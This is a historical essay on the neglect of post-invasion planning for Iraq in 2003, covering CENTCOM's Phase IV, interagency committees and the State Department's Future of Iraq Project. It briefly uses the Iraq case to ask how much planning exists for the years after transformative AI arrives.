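# Neglect of post-invasion planning for Iraq in 2003, and the same question asked of preparation for transformative AI

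## The invasion of Iraq and the question it raises

In March 2003 the United States, with forces from Britain, Australia and Poland, invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam Hussein, who had ruled the country since 1979. Major combat took about three weeks. The occupation that followed began with looting across the country, and an insurgency was under way when it formally ended in June 2004. American commanders had a detailed plan for defeating the Iraqi army, and it worked. But they had no workable plan for governing Iraq or keeping order afterwards, even though officials in several departments had spent much of 2002 studying that problem.

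People preparing for a single major event can neglect to plan for its aftermath, as happened with the invasion of Iraq. This may be happening now with artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and researchers are preparing for the arrival of very powerful AI, which raises the question of how much of that effort goes to the years after it arrives.

Iraq was already in poor shape before the invasion. *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history of the reconstruction by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), the official watchdog over American spending there, traces the decline. Saddam's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, killed half a million Iraqis. His invasion of Kuwait in 1990 led to a heavy defeat in the Gulf War of 1991 and a decade of United Nations sanctions. Iraq's annual output peaked at $74.9 billion in 1990 and stayed under $20 billion for most of the next decade,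 and about 60 per cent of the population came to depend heavily on government food rations. Throughout, a Sunni Arab elite held power over a Shi'a majority and over the Kurds of the north.

Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act. The act paid for opposition groups and propaganda but stopped short of direct military action, as Joyce Battle recounts in *The Iraq War – Part I* (2010), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary. Battle argues that the administration of President George W. Bush was well on the way to war before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The administration's main public reason for invading was that it believed Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was working towards nuclear ones. Searchers found no stockpiles of these weapons after the war.

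### From the order to plan to the handover

Planning began in secret. SIGIR dates the first step to 29 September 2001, when Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld ordered a review of the existing war plans. On 27 November Rumsfeld flew to Tampa, Florida, to see General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military headquarters responsible for the Middle East. He told Franks to prepare a plan for removing Saddam by force. Rumsfeld's notes for the meeting, which the National Security Archive has published, include the phrase "Decapitation of government". They also include a line about the aftermath from Douglas Feith, his under secretary for policy: "important to have ideas in advance about who would rule afterwards".

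| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November 2001 | Rumsfeld orders Franks to plan the removal of Saddam Hussein |
| August 2002 | Bush and his advisers widen the planning to include civilian agencies |
| 20 January 2003 | A presidential directive gives the Pentagon responsibility for post-war Iraq |
| 20 March 2003 | The invasion begins |
| 9 April 2003 | Baghdad falls |
| 1 May 2003 | Bush announces the end of major combat |
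| 12 May 2003 | L. Paul Bremer arrives in Baghdad to head the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) |
| 28 June 2004 | The CPA dissolves and hands authority to an Iraqi interim government |

The directive of January 2003 led to the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA), a Pentagon office under the retired general Jay Garner. ORHA was created only eight weeks before the invasion, and more than a year after CENTCOM had started on the war plan, according to *After Saddam* (Bensahel et al., 2008), a RAND study for the US Army. Garner's staff began to enter Baghdad on 21 April, but they lacked the powers of a government. Bremer, who had those powers, did not arrive until nearly five weeks after the city fell.

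Bush's speech of 1 May, given aboard the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln off San Diego, falls inside that gap. In the White House text, *President Bush Announces Major Combat Operations in Iraq Have Ended* (2003), he says that parts of the country were still dangerous, leaders of the old regime were at large, hundreds of suspected weapons sites had yet to be searched, and Iraq needed rebuilding and a new government. "The transition from dictatorship to democracy will take time", he said. The speech shows that the White House knew there would be an aftermath. But Bush also thanked Rumsfeld and Franks for "a job well done", and nothing in the text suggests that the harder part of the job had begun three weeks earlier and was going wrong.

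### The bodies that planned the war

Bush and Vice President Richard Cheney led the administration. Presidents settle foreign and military policy with the heads of the departments in the National Security Council (NSC). National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice ran the NSC staff, whose work included coordinating the departments. When a working group could not agree, the question went to a committee of deputy heads and then, if necessary, to a committee of Rice and the secretaries of state and defence.

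The Pentagon controlled most of the planning. Rumsfeld led it, with Paul Wolfowitz as his deputy and Feith in charge of policy. Franks took his guidance from Rumsfeld, so the war plan went through the Pentagon and bypassed everyone else. The Combined Forces Land Component Command (CFLCC), the headquarters for the ground invasion, reported to CENTCOM. Lieutenant General Paul Mikolashek led CFLCC until September 2002, when Lieutenant General David McKiernan took over. CENTCOM also made CFLCC responsible for the initial period after the fighting, although it already had the most combat to plan.

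Two civilian bodies knew more about rebuilding countries, but their heads had no authority over Franks. Colin Powell, a retired general, headed the State Department, where the Future of Iraq Project brought together Iraqi exiles and experts to study what the country would need. Andrew Natsios headed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which did most of its work by paying international organisations, charities and private companies.

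These departments disagreed about how long the occupation should last and how much it should cover. According to SIGIR, Rumsfeld believed that power should pass quickly to an interim Iraqi authority, and Pentagon officials expected American troops to leave within months. Some senior officials at the State Department expected a commitment lasting years and extending from the courts to the electricity grid. The NSC did not resolve this disagreement before the invasion. It is hard to see how it could have approved one plan for the aftermath while its members disagreed about whether the United States would govern Iraq at all.

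RAND's central finding is that many agencies identified likely post-war problems in 2002 and early 2003 and proposed ways of handling them, so the common conclusion that nobody planned is mistaken. Some of the proposals now look prescient, but "few if any made it into the serious planning process" for the war. Senior officials' optimistic assumptions kept them out, as did senior commanders' belief that civilians would take over once the fighting stopped.

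RAND's study is limited as evidence. The Army paid for it and had an interest in who was blamed, most of the people interviewed stayed anonymous, and several of the researchers had worked for the CPA. But Feith, who had the opposite interest, agrees on the basic point. In *Misconception 6*, a page on the website of his memoir *War and Decision*, he defends the administration by arguing that the government did plan and did anticipate sectarian violence, a power vacuum and severe disorder. Foreseeing severe disorder is of little use unless somebody has the troops and the orders to deal with it, so if Feith is right, the neglect is even harder to explain.

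### The four phases of the war plan

American planners divide a campaign into phases, each with its own tasks and troop requirements. Lauren Fish's *Painting by Numbers* (2016) traces this scheme to 1993, when the Pentagon was working out how large a force the country needed after the Cold War. The Pentagon took as its model a conventional war like the Gulf War, against a regional power that had invaded a neighbour. The United States would halt the invader, build up its own forces, win decisively, and then leave some troops behind to keep the peace. The model was adequate for estimating the size of the force, but according to Fish, the military later applied it to war in general and kept its assumptions, including that victory would be quick and the task afterwards light. The Gulf War had given no reason to doubt the second assumption, because it left Saddam's government in place.

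CENTCOM's plan for Iraq, OPLAN 1003V, also had four phases:

- Phase I: win international support and prepare to move forces into the region.
- Phase II: "shape the battlespace", which means weakening the enemy and preparing the ground before the main attack.
- Phase III: major combat, until the regime's forces had surrendered or lost and its leaders were dead, captured or powerless.
- Phase IV: everything after that, including security, relief, reconstruction and the return of government to Iraqis.

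When Franks first took the plan to Bush on 28 December 2001, he expected Phase IV to last years, longer than any of the other three phases. RAND reports that the conditions he set for completing it were that Iraq have a representative government, be able to defend its borders and keep order at home, and have no weapons of mass destruction. The war's purpose therefore lay in Phase IV, because all the conditions that would make it worthwhile to destroy a government in Phase III belonged there.

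Even if the briefing chart is weak evidence of broader aims, the war's success depended on what happened after the invasion. Rumsfeld and Feith spoke of liberation, and perhaps they would have counted the war a success once Saddam was gone and could threaten nobody. But somebody still had to secure the weapons that the administration believed were there and make sure that whoever ruled next was no worse. In August 2002, Bush signed a strategy document that went much further and included a promise of "a pluralistic and democratic Iraq" and a sustained American role in reconstruction.

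RAND concludes that "wars do not end when major conflict ends" but when new political circumstances replace those that caused them. It also criticises planning a war in sequential phases, because this hides how much the fighting determines what comes next. A larger invading force, for instance, might have compelled Iraqi units to surrender instead of going home with their weapons, as they did. A decision about Phase III would then have changed the problem to be solved in Phase IV.

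### Preparing for the event and for what follows it

In most large undertakings, people build their preparations around one step, the decisive event. In Iraq, it was the defeat of Saddam's regime. In the aftermath, the period that follows, people either achieve the purpose of the event or fail to. What happens when people focus their preparation on the decisive event?

There is a respectable case for concentrating on the event, here the invasion, rather than its aftermath. The event comes first, and the US had to win the war before it could govern Iraq. The event is also easier to plan for, because it has a known opponent and a clear test of success. The aftermath depends on how the event goes, so early plans for it may go to waste. The US government prepared in detail for only one post-war emergency, a humanitarian crisis with refugees and shortages of food, water and medicine. That crisis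 never came, partly because the fast campaign left supply networks largely intact.

The aftermath of an invasion begins whether or not anyone is ready, and by then it is late to recruit staff, find money or settle who is in charge. The same institutions had shown that they could plan ahead. In 1991, when Cheney was secretary of defence, American and Kuwaiti officials planned the reconstruction of Kuwait before its liberation, and SIGIR describes a quick recovery. Kuwait was an easier case, since it was small and rich and had a government waiting to return, but it still shows that the Pentagon could plan for the aftermath while it had a war to fight.

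Iraq also shows that people can neglect the aftermath either by ignoring it or by studying it at length in offices that have no influence over decisions. Washington in 2002 had many working groups and papers on post-war Iraq, so the amount of study was a poor guide to how ready the government was. RAND concedes that claims about whether better preparation would have rescued the occupation cannot be proved.

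With artificial intelligence, the decisive event is the arrival of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, writing for a grant-making organisation in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition rests on AI's effect on society, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, here as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what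 its developers or users intend. Even if that task succeeds and the systems do as their users wish, people would still have to settle whose wishes count, how to live if their labour no longer earns a wage, and how countries with such systems should treat countries without them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that people cannot picture what AI going well would look like. Some have begun this work; Rich Girven describes exercises that put experts through imagined crises on the "Day After AGI". Iraq is a reason to ask how much work of this kind exists and whether anyone with the power to decide will use it.

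## The war plan and its last phase, November 2001 to February 2003

When Rumsfeld flew to Tampa in November 2001, CENTCOM already had a plan for war with Iraq, last updated in 1998. The plan called for more than 380,000 troops, according to Battle and Blanton (2007) in *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*, an edition of CENTCOM's declassified briefing slides. According to the National Security Archive (2010), the officers who briefed Rumsfeld that month described a force of around 500,000 that would need about seven months to deploy. Rumsfeld rejected this force as too large and too slow.

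Franks needed little persuading. In the Miller Center's *Tommy Franks Oral History*, a 2014 interview, he calls the old plan "massive and cumbersome and very slow". He believed better intelligence and tracking let a smaller army overwhelm the enemy only at the points that mattered. Over the next thirteen months, he and his commanders worked through several versions, which Battle and Blanton set out in a chronology.

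| Version | Date | How the war would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's estimate | December 2001 | Invasion by 275,000 troops |
| Generated Start | February 2002 | 30 days' notice and 60 days to deploy, building to 275,000 troops |
| Running Start | May 2002 | Air strikes, then a ground attack by as few as two army brigades and one marine unit while others were still arriving |
| Hybrid | August 2002 | Quick mobilisation in the region, an air campaign, then a ground invasion |
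| Cobra II | December 2002 | A larger ground force, close to Generated Start |

Cobra II, McKiernan's plan for the ground war, supported CENTCOM's overall plan, OPLAN 1003V. The version of 1003V that CENTCOM published in February 2003 was 89 pages long, with thousands of pages of appendices.

The versions of the war plan differ in how many troops would attack and how much time those troops would have to assemble. In a history of the invasion quoted by Battle and Blanton, Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor conclude that Bush, Cheney, Rumsfeld and Franks spent most of their energy on the easiest task, beating a weakened army, and least on the hardest. They add that the United States never had enough troops to guard the hundreds of suspected weapons sites or Iraq's long borders. If the weapons had existed, someone could have taken them during the invasion, which was meant to secure them.

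### "Years, not months"

For his briefing to Bush on 28 December 2001, Franks put the four phases of the campaign on backup slides, and RAND reports that he turned to them only because Powell asked a question after the briefing. The phases entered the formal presentation in February 2002. The chart for Phase IV showed the timeline as a broken arrow, with its length marked "unknown". Franks told Bush to expect "years, not months", and Bush approved the general idea of a four-phase campaign.

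In early 2002 CENTCOM expected the first three phases together to take up to 135 days. By August it had cut its estimate for Phase III to 90 days, while Phase IV stayed open-ended. Franks told Bush in February that the force would keep growing after the fighting, perhaps to 250,000 troops, or until it had achieved the aims of Phase IV. In August he gave 250,000 again, as the most troops he expected to have in Iraq when combat ended. RAND could not establish how he arrived at that number. Commanders in the region and the Army's staff in Washington assumed that troops would keep arriving after the regime fell, but Rumsfeld and Franks stopped the flow when American forces entered Baghdad.

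Much of this account comes from Franks's memoir, *American Soldier*. He published it in the summer of 2004, when the occupation was going badly and he had good reason to show that he had seen trouble coming. That August he told *Time* that rebuilding Iraq was "never ever going to be done in a year or 18 months" (Thompson, 2004). In *A Modern Major General*, a scathing review of the memoir, Bacevich points out that Franks's own plan did not provide for anything close to 250,000 occupation troops.

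The declassified slides date from 2002, so they are better evidence of what Franks expected than his memoir is. A slide from May 2002 gives the length of Phase IV as "months", but the August set includes a timetable on which the American force would shrink to 5,000 by December 2006, 45 months after the invasion. When Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, published the slides in 2007, he called the expectation of mere months a delusion. That is a little unfair, since the August timetable covers nearly four years, and the National Security Archive (2013) later described it as three to four years. Franks's claim that he expected a long Phase IV is therefore fairly well supported. His planners were much more optimistic about what those years would be like than about how long they would last. They expected a steady withdrawal and, at the end of it, a "stable democratic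 Iraqi government".

The December plan, as SIGIR describes it, was for a rapid handover to a provisional Iraqi government and a small military presence afterwards. This is compatible with "years, not months" if planners expected those years to be quiet. In 2002 they could expect a long stay without committing the troops, police and money needed to prepare for a violent one.

### The warning of catastrophic success

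On 5 August 2002, Franks briefed Bush and the NSC again and raised the danger of what he called "catastrophic success". He meant that the war could end before anyone was ready for what followed if the Iraqi army fell apart early in the campaign, a coup toppled Saddam, or the Shi'a and the Kurds rebelled. RAND says he was particularly worried about lawlessness and violence straight after the fighting.

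NSC members broadly agreed that, if this happened, coalition forces would carry on until they had restored order and Iraqis could govern themselves. Franks also told them that well-funded projects employing large numbers of Iraqis would be the key to Phase IV, and that American troops should leave when Iraq had an effective government, not on a fixed date. Nobody objected. Franks and his staff disagreed about where to start. His staff thought rebuilding was impossible without security, while he thought security was impossible without rebuilding, but both accepted that the two went together.

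Seven months before the invasion, the president and his advisers had discussed the collapse of order and agreed that American troops would have to deal with it. Later that month, Bush signed his strategy for Iraq, the NSC set up a new committee, and the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, instructed CENTCOM to start planning to administer Iraq for an interim period.

At CENTCOM, though, most of the staff kept working on Phases I to III. According to SIGIR, Phase IV was assigned to two majors, Thomas Fisher and Ray Eiriz, who had served in Bosnia and Kosovo. Colonel John Agoglia, one of the command's main planners, recalled that "there wasn't a whole lot of intellectual energy being focused on Phase IV". CENTCOM's planning staff began a detailed plan for it only after publishing 1003V, about a month before the war.

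No one turned the NSC's agreement into a number of troops either. RAND finds that neither CENTCOM nor Rumsfeld's office systematically worked out what forces Phase IV would need. One official explained that Rumsfeld's office had left this to CENTCOM and the Joint Staff. In early 2003, CFLCC's planners came to a more pessimistic version of Franks's warning, but by then they could only spread out the units they had.

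Franks's account of the phrase helps explain why so little happened. He says he and Rumsfeld used it to argue that Washington needed policies ready for occupation and reconstruction. The Pentagon regarded most of Phase IV, apart from immediate security and emergency repairs, as work for civilian departments. Franks had identified the danger correctly, but he was leaving other people to deal with it. His commanders still had to decide where to put their troops on the day the regime fell, and his warning did not change that part of the plan.

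### What the planners assumed

CENTCOM's planners and the officials above them relied on five main assumptions about the end of the fighting:

- The State Department would have promoted a "broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion began.
- Iraqi units would stay in their garrisons or surrender intact, and the coalition could then use them to keep order.
- Iraq's ministries and local police would go on working.
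- Civilians would soon take over responsibility for the country.
- More American troops would arrive for as long as Phase IV needed them.

The planners hoped to build a paramilitary security force from the better units of the defeated army. It would work beside coalition troops and prevent fighting between ethnic, religious and tribal groups. Franks thought this had worked in Afghanistan, where American forces had overthrown the Taliban in late 2001. RAND is doubtful, because the Afghan model's value outside Kabul was uncertain, and Iraq was mostly urban, with deep divisions and no obvious successor government. The plan was also in tension with Phase III, the invasion, which included a campaign of propaganda and psychological operations to break the Iraqi army's will to fight. Soldiers who lose the will to fight may surrender as a unit, but they may also go home, and CENTCOM's plan for keeping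 order depended on their surrender.

Most of these assumptions reduced the number of Americans needed, and they depended on one another. If the army dispersed, the police would matter more, and if the police left too, only coalition troops would remain. RAND reports that civilian officials made no plans in case their assumptions proved wrong.

CENTCOM divided Phase IV into three overlapping stages, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, in which the lead would pass from the military to an American civilian authority and then to the Iraqis. According to the endnotes of SIGIR's history, this scheme goes back to the 1998 plan. The planners gave the stages no fixed lengths because Washington had not decided whether Iraqis would take power at once or after a period of American rule. The civilian authority that was supposed to lead Bravo did not exist in 2002.

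The civilians believed that the Pentagon was handling security. An NSC working group on relief, led by Elliott Abrams of the NSC staff and Robin Cleveland of the White House budget office, asked for a briefing on how public order would be kept but never received one. The Pentagon said it had post-war security well in hand. When the Justice Department proposed sending police trainers, it was told that this fell outside the group's remit. Participants told SIGIR that the group assumed a short war, little damage and enough oil money to pay for nearly all the rebuilding. The group also assumed that somebody would "pull a Karzai out of the hat", meaning an exile whom the country would accept, as Afghans had accepted Hamid Karzai. Franks heard the group's findings twice and approved.

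Soldiers expected to hand civilians a country in good order, but the civilians were relying on them to establish that order. Very few people had seen both sets of plans, though anyone who had could have noticed the gap.

### A plan that few people could see

One of the August 2002 slides describes the planning as "limited to a very small group" and as thinking "outside the box" but "inside a compartment". A compartment is a category of secret that only named people may see, and this one was code-named POLO STEP. Franks and Rumsfeld were furious when the military analyst William Arkin revealed its existence in the *Los Angeles Times* in June 2002. Rumsfeld ordered an inquiry in which, by Arkin's account, more than 1,000 military and contractor staff were questioned. Franks had told reporters a month before the leak, ten days after taking Running Start to Bush, that his boss had not yet asked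 him for a plan.

For the first three months of 2002, a handful of CENTCOM officers planned all four phases. Franks did not gather the commanders of his land, air and naval forces to discuss the invasion until 21 March. Even after that, commanders often worked from briefing slides instead of written orders. McKiernan complained that "nobody wants to plan against PowerPoint slides".

Secrecy did more harm to planning for Phase IV, the aftermath, than to planning for the invasion. Franks could clear the soldiers he needed for Phase III one by one, and they were already under his command. Phase IV needed people from the State Department, USAID, the Justice Department and charities, and RAND found no record that CENTCOM planned jointly with any of them the way its own headquarters did with each other. When the deputy heads of departments met to discuss Iraq in 2002, the NSC listed the sessions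 on its internal calendar as "regional affairs" to hide their purpose from other NSC staff.

Diplomacy then hindered planning further in the autumn of 2002, when the United States was pressing its case at the United Nations. On 15 October, Feith proposed to the NSC that Rumsfeld should control the whole post-war effort, with a general and a civilian coordinator both reporting to CENTCOM. Lieutenant General George Casey, a senior officer on the Joint Staff, told SIGIR that the departments lost two months fighting over who would be in charge. On 18 October, Rumsfeld asked Feith to set up an office to prepare the civil administration of Iraq, but he cancelled the order a few days later. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, later told Feith that Bush did not want visible preparations for a post-war Iraq while he was still saying that war might be avoided.

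The build-up of troops around Iraq continued through the same months because it put pressure on Saddam and so helped the diplomacy. Preparing to govern Iraq, however, looked like proof that Bush had already decided to invade. This was a real difficulty, and the British government had the same worry. But secret staff work on police numbers or the protection of ministries would have revealed little, and the administration had already kept much larger plans secret.

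### The Executive Steering Group

In August 2002 Rice set up the Executive Steering Group, an NSC committee that Casey had designed. It was the best chance of joining the military and civilian plans. The Joint Staff had been running exercises on the war plan that spring and summer and wanted other departments to take part, but no standing body could bring them in. Frank Miller of the NSC staff chaired the group, which met three times a week until the invasion. Its members came from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the Joint Staff and Cheney's office.

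The steering group's members spent most of that time on the war. They usually worked on securing the use of foreign bases and airspace, speeding up military construction, and finding out what allies could contribute. These tasks were urgent and had deadlines, and the members also had to prepare for the deputy heads' twice-weekly meetings on Iraq. Abrams and Cleveland's working group, which reported to the steering group, was mainly responsible for post-war questions. The Iraq Political-Military Cell, a staff directly beneath the steering group, also spent much of its time on post-war questions and based its work on the working group's output. But the cell's job was to coordinate the departments' plans, and it had no mandate to make its own.

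Poor attendance weakened the group too. The CIA missed many meetings. Rumsfeld's office sent different people at different times, often too junior to make decisions, and other parts of the Pentagon arrived with positions of their own. This mattered because only Rumsfeld's office connected the people planning the war with those issuing strategic guidance.

When the invasion began, the Executive Steering Group stopped meeting. The NSC revived it after major combat ended, to deal with emerging post-war problems. RAND mentions this only in a footnote, but it suggests that the members thought their job ended when the invasion began. The main committee for coordinating the departments was therefore not meeting during the weeks of combat, which were the last chance to prepare for Phase IV.

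### The Office of Special Plans

Feith's policy staff at the Pentagon had a separate group working on Iraq. In August 2002 he added more than a dozen temporary staff to a small section that dealt with Iraq and Iran, and renamed it the Office of Special Plans. He later explained that calling it an Iraq planning office might have undercut American diplomacy. The vague name attracted suspicion, and some journalists confused the office with a two-person cell that reviewed intelligence on terrorist networks. RAND found that the Office of Special Plans had no part in intelligence work.

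The office wrote policy papers on subjects from oil to war crimes trials, but it spent much of its time on who should govern Iraq. Its staff favoured a government made up mostly of exiles because they wanted to hand over power quickly. They reasoned that vetting people who had lived under Saddam, to keep out Ba'ath Party members, would take a long time, and that a government of exiles could be ready sooner, possibly even before the war. The State Department and the CIA replied that Iraqis would not regard a government of only exiles as legitimate.

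The Pentagon never won agreement for its proposal, and some of its officials were still angry about this in 2004. They told RAND that the interim government that took office that June consisted entirely of exiles anyway, and that the same people could have been in power by the autumn of 2003, with less Iraqi hostility to the American presence. They may be right, but nobody can know whether Iraqis would have accepted the exiles earlier. More immediately, CENTCOM's planning assumed a provisional government, and the departments that were supposed to produce it could not agree on who should be in it.

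The office also helped create the Free Iraqi Forces, a unit of exiles who were to fight alongside the Americans and encourage Iraqi soldiers to defect. Several hundred candidates trained in Hungary, but fewer than a hundred deployed. CENTCOM saw little value in the exiles, partly because it thought poorly vetted fighters would endanger its troops. The office's staff assumed that the Iraqi army would survive the war and could work on reconstruction while officials vetted its members.

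People disagree about how widely the office shared its work. SIGIR reports that officials who later managed post-war Iraq discovered relevant papers that nobody had shown them. Feith rejected this in written comments, calling the office "one of the most transparent offices in the United States Government". RAND's interviewees elsewhere in government complained more narrowly that the office brought finished papers to meetings without consulting other departments first.

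### What Rumsfeld told the planners

According to SIGIR's history, Rumsfeld did not at the outset advise CENTCOM's planners to prepare for a long military occupation, and he presumed somebody else, probably the State Department, would govern Iraq. This account is based on interviews with three of those planners: Agoglia, Brigadier General Mark Scheid and Colonel Michael Fitzgerald, who was chief of war plans.

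Rumsfeld disputed the suggestion that he had discouraged planning for Phase IV. In a comment sent in November 2008 and printed in the endnotes of SIGIR's history, he said that neither he nor others present could recall any guidance that amounted to asking CENTCOM not to do it. He said that Franks would confirm this, and added, "Nor would I have minimized its importance". The same note quotes Fitzgerald as saying, "We, CENTCOM, were not in charge of designating and developing the government".

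SIGIR says Rumsfeld did not ask for a plan to occupy Iraq, and Rumsfeld denies that he told anyone not to plan for the aftermath. Both statements can be true. Phase IV was in Franks's slides from December 2001, so Rumsfeld cannot have suppressed it altogether. But he had made his preferences clear. He and Feith believed a large American presence made local people dependent, and the early success in Afghanistan seemed to prove them right. Powell told SIGIR that the guidance from Rumsfeld, the NSC and the White House was to have a post-war government running in about three months.

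Franks told the Miller Center about a planning meeting, perhaps in late 2002, at which Bush asked how much old people in Iraq received from the state. Rice thought it was about $3 a month, and Bush said they should double it so that at least somebody would like the Americans. Some minutes later Rumsfeld returned to the subject and compared helping Iraq to holding a child's bicycle seat. He warned that once the Americans put their hands on it, they would struggle to let go. The increase never happened. Franks thought that Bush had "the day after" on his mind and that everyone else in the room had been wrong. Planners who worked for Rumsfeld could see without being told that a plan for a long and expensive occupation would be unwelcome.

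Franks could also have assigned more than two majors to Phase IV. By January 2003 he had spent a year telling the president that it would last longer than the rest of the war put together. He told the Miller Center that post-combat planning "was not as good as it should have been", and that he had wanted Powell to work on governing Iraq after the war and leave the size of the invasion force alone. That division of labour made sense only if Powell's department had authority over the aftermath, and from January 2003 it did not.

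## The Future of Iraq Project and how it was sidelined, October 2001 to April 2003

The State Department began the Future of Iraq Project, its planning for Iraq after Saddam, in October 2001, a month before Rumsfeld ordered Franks to plan Saddam's removal. *New State Department Releases on the "Future of Iraq" Project* (Hassen 2006), an introduction to declassified papers, dates the start to less than a month after the attacks of 11 September. The project began about 17 months before the invasion, whereas ORHA, the Pentagon's office for postwar Iraq, had only eight weeks to prepare.

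Thomas Warrick, of the department's Bureau of Near Eastern Affairs, ran the project. People in Washington considered him an opponent of the war, but he thought the department should prepare for it anyway. In the magazine article *Blind Into Baghdad*, Fallows (2004) reports that Warrick told associates he was nervous that the administration would really invade, "and the day after they'll turn to us and ask, 'Now what?'"

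### How the project worked

Powell approved the project and its list of subjects on 4 February 2002, and by June Congress had approved $5 million for it. At a first planning meeting in April, Iraqis and officials chose the first five subjects: public health, water and farming, public finance, public outreach, and transitional justice (dealing with the crimes of a fallen regime). The plan grew to 15 working groups by the end of April and eventually to 17. Hassen counts 14 groups that actually met, in 33 meetings between July 2002 and early April 2003.

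More than 200 Iraqis took part, among them engineers, lawyers, doctors and businesspeople. The State Department called them "free Iraqis". It explained in a July 2002 cable, published in the National Security Archive's *State Department experts warned CENTCOM before Iraq war about lack of plans* (2005), that the term meant people living abroad or in northern Iraq, where the Kurds governed themselves. The department asked opposition groups for names but also looked for people outside exile politics. Several agencies vetted each nominee, and the department made the final choice, seeking a range of views.

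The department wanted the discussion to be the Iraqis' own. An American official chaired the meetings, which usually lasted a day and a half, but the Iraqis sat at the main table and did most of the talking. Observers from other departments sat behind them. RAND reports that the organisers chose this seating to show that the Americans' role was secondary. This made political sense, but it meant that the departments that would have to act on the conclusions only observed the discussion.

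Feisal Istrabadi, an Iraqi-American lawyer who took part, gave Warrick much of the credit for keeping the project open. In an article by David Rieff, excerpted in The Foreign Service Journal (2004), Istrabadi says Warrick was "fanatically devoted" to the idea that nobody should dominate it. Participants ranged from monarchists to communists, and moderate Islamists were heard too. Some of the Iraqis had never before sat down together to discuss what they wanted for the country. State Department officials told RAND they thought the meetings mattered as much as anything the groups wrote.

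The groups' written work filled 13 volumes, but published page counts differ. Hassen gives 1,200 pages and RAND more than 2,000. Fallows, who read the whole set, gives 2,500, including several hundred in Arabic, and mentions an additional volume with a summary and overview. His figure is probably the best, and RAND's is consistent with it. Nobody explains Hassen's lower count, but it may leave out appendices. The transitional justice group, for instance, attached 28 appendices, many of them draft laws, to a main report of only 33 pages.

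### Looting, police and electricity

The working groups' best-known warning was about looting. In *Transitional Justice in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), the Working Group on Transitional Justice in Iraq and the Iraqi Jurists' Association warned that criminals might use the period straight after the regime fell to "engage in acts of killing, plunder, looting". They feared this because Saddam's victims wanted revenge, the police might collapse, and Saddam had released all the country's common criminals from prison. Much the same had happened during the March 1991 uprising, after the Gulf War.

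The jurists proposed nine measures:

- a 24-hour curfew on the first day, relaxed gradually as order returned
- orders to all police forces to stay on guard and arrest offenders
- patrols by coalition troops in every major city, especially around utilities and important government buildings
- instructions to tribal and clan leaders to control the countryside
- announcements of the new laws, with a stern warning against revenge, through all the media and from aircraft
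- orders to border guards and army units on the border to block escape routes
- appeals to hospital, water, electricity and other utility workers to report for duty
- appeals to officials and the public to protect state property, including museums
- the immediate creation of investigation teams, courts and reconciliation committees

This advice is good and specific, but only the proposal for patrols explicitly involves coalition troops. Most of the others assume that Iraqi policemen, border guards, soldiers and civil servants would still be at their posts and obey a new authority. CENTCOM's planners made the same assumption. The jurists had noticed that Iraq's security forces might break down, but they did not say who would enforce a curfew if that happened or how many troops the patrols would need.

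The measures also appear near the end of a document mainly about trials, amnesties and legal reform, where a planner working on Baghdad's security would have had little reason to look. The report is dated March 2003, the month of the invasion.

Other groups dealt with the police more directly. According to Hassen, the group on corruption wanted the Americans and Iraqis to reform the police and train new officers quickly, both to handle ordinary crime and to prevent revenge attacks and keep gangs from spreading. It suggested that former soldiers with no record of torture or corruption could help recruit and train the force. Training would have required money, facilities, and trainers like those the Justice Department proposed without success.

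The group on the economy wanted the electricity grid running at once, because water supplies and jobs depended on it. Its members thought this "could go a long way to determining Iraqis' attitudes toward Coalition forces". The group on water and farming put clean water first for the same reason. Fallows found that the urgency of restoring both services was a recurring theme of the papers. The exiles' advice on how to win over the population implied that damage to the grid during Phase III would make Phase IV harder.

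### Ba'athists and jobless soldiers

Critics later used the papers on the Ba'ath Party and the army against Bremer, whose first orders in May 2003 removed many party members from public posts, a policy called de-Ba'athification, and dissolved the army. The group on democratic principles had warned about the risks of both steps. It wrote that de-Ba'athification should not mean "the total abolition of the current administration", because the administration also held society together. It added that former Ba'athists who were not reabsorbed into the new order, especially soldiers, could become a "destabilizing element", particularly if they had no work. At the transitional justice group's first meeting, in July 2002, an Iraqi had already said that nobody could treat party membership as a crime in itself.

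The exiles wanted to remove Saddam's henchmen from the army without alienating ordinary troops. One group set out steps for disarming soldiers and returning them to civilian life, with a promise of legal rights, work and education. The defence policy working group aimed to restructure the armed forces into a unifying institution that stayed out of politics and helped with rebuilding.

Bremer's defenders could also quote these papers. The democratic principles group overwhelmingly endorsed de-Ba'athification "of all facets of Iraqi life". The transitional justice working group wanted a law banning the Ba'ath Party immediately after the regime fell. It also proposed ending conscription and disbanding the special security agencies, among which it counted the Special Republican Guard. The exiles mostly agreed that the party and the worst of Saddam's forces had to go. But they were also concerned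 about the people who would lose their jobs, and a planner in a hurry could easily have kept the purge and ignored that concern.

They were also divided about how long the Americans should stay. After the democratic principles group first met, in September 2002, officials noted that many participants thought the United States should prepare for five to ten years in Iraq. The overview volume also calls for a commitment like those to Germany and Japan after 1945. But it records that the "military government idea did not go down well", and Fallows found that nearly every group wanted the military occupation to be brief. He points out that many participants were exiles who expected to benefit if power passed quickly to Iraqis, though they had no obvious following inside the country.

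### What the papers left out

The groups' work was uneven, as the organisers had expected. The transitional justice group produced more than 200 pages, the local government group 44 and the education group six. The public health group met only once, for two days in October 2002. The group on refugees and displaced people never met, and neither did the one on preserving Iraq's cultural heritage.

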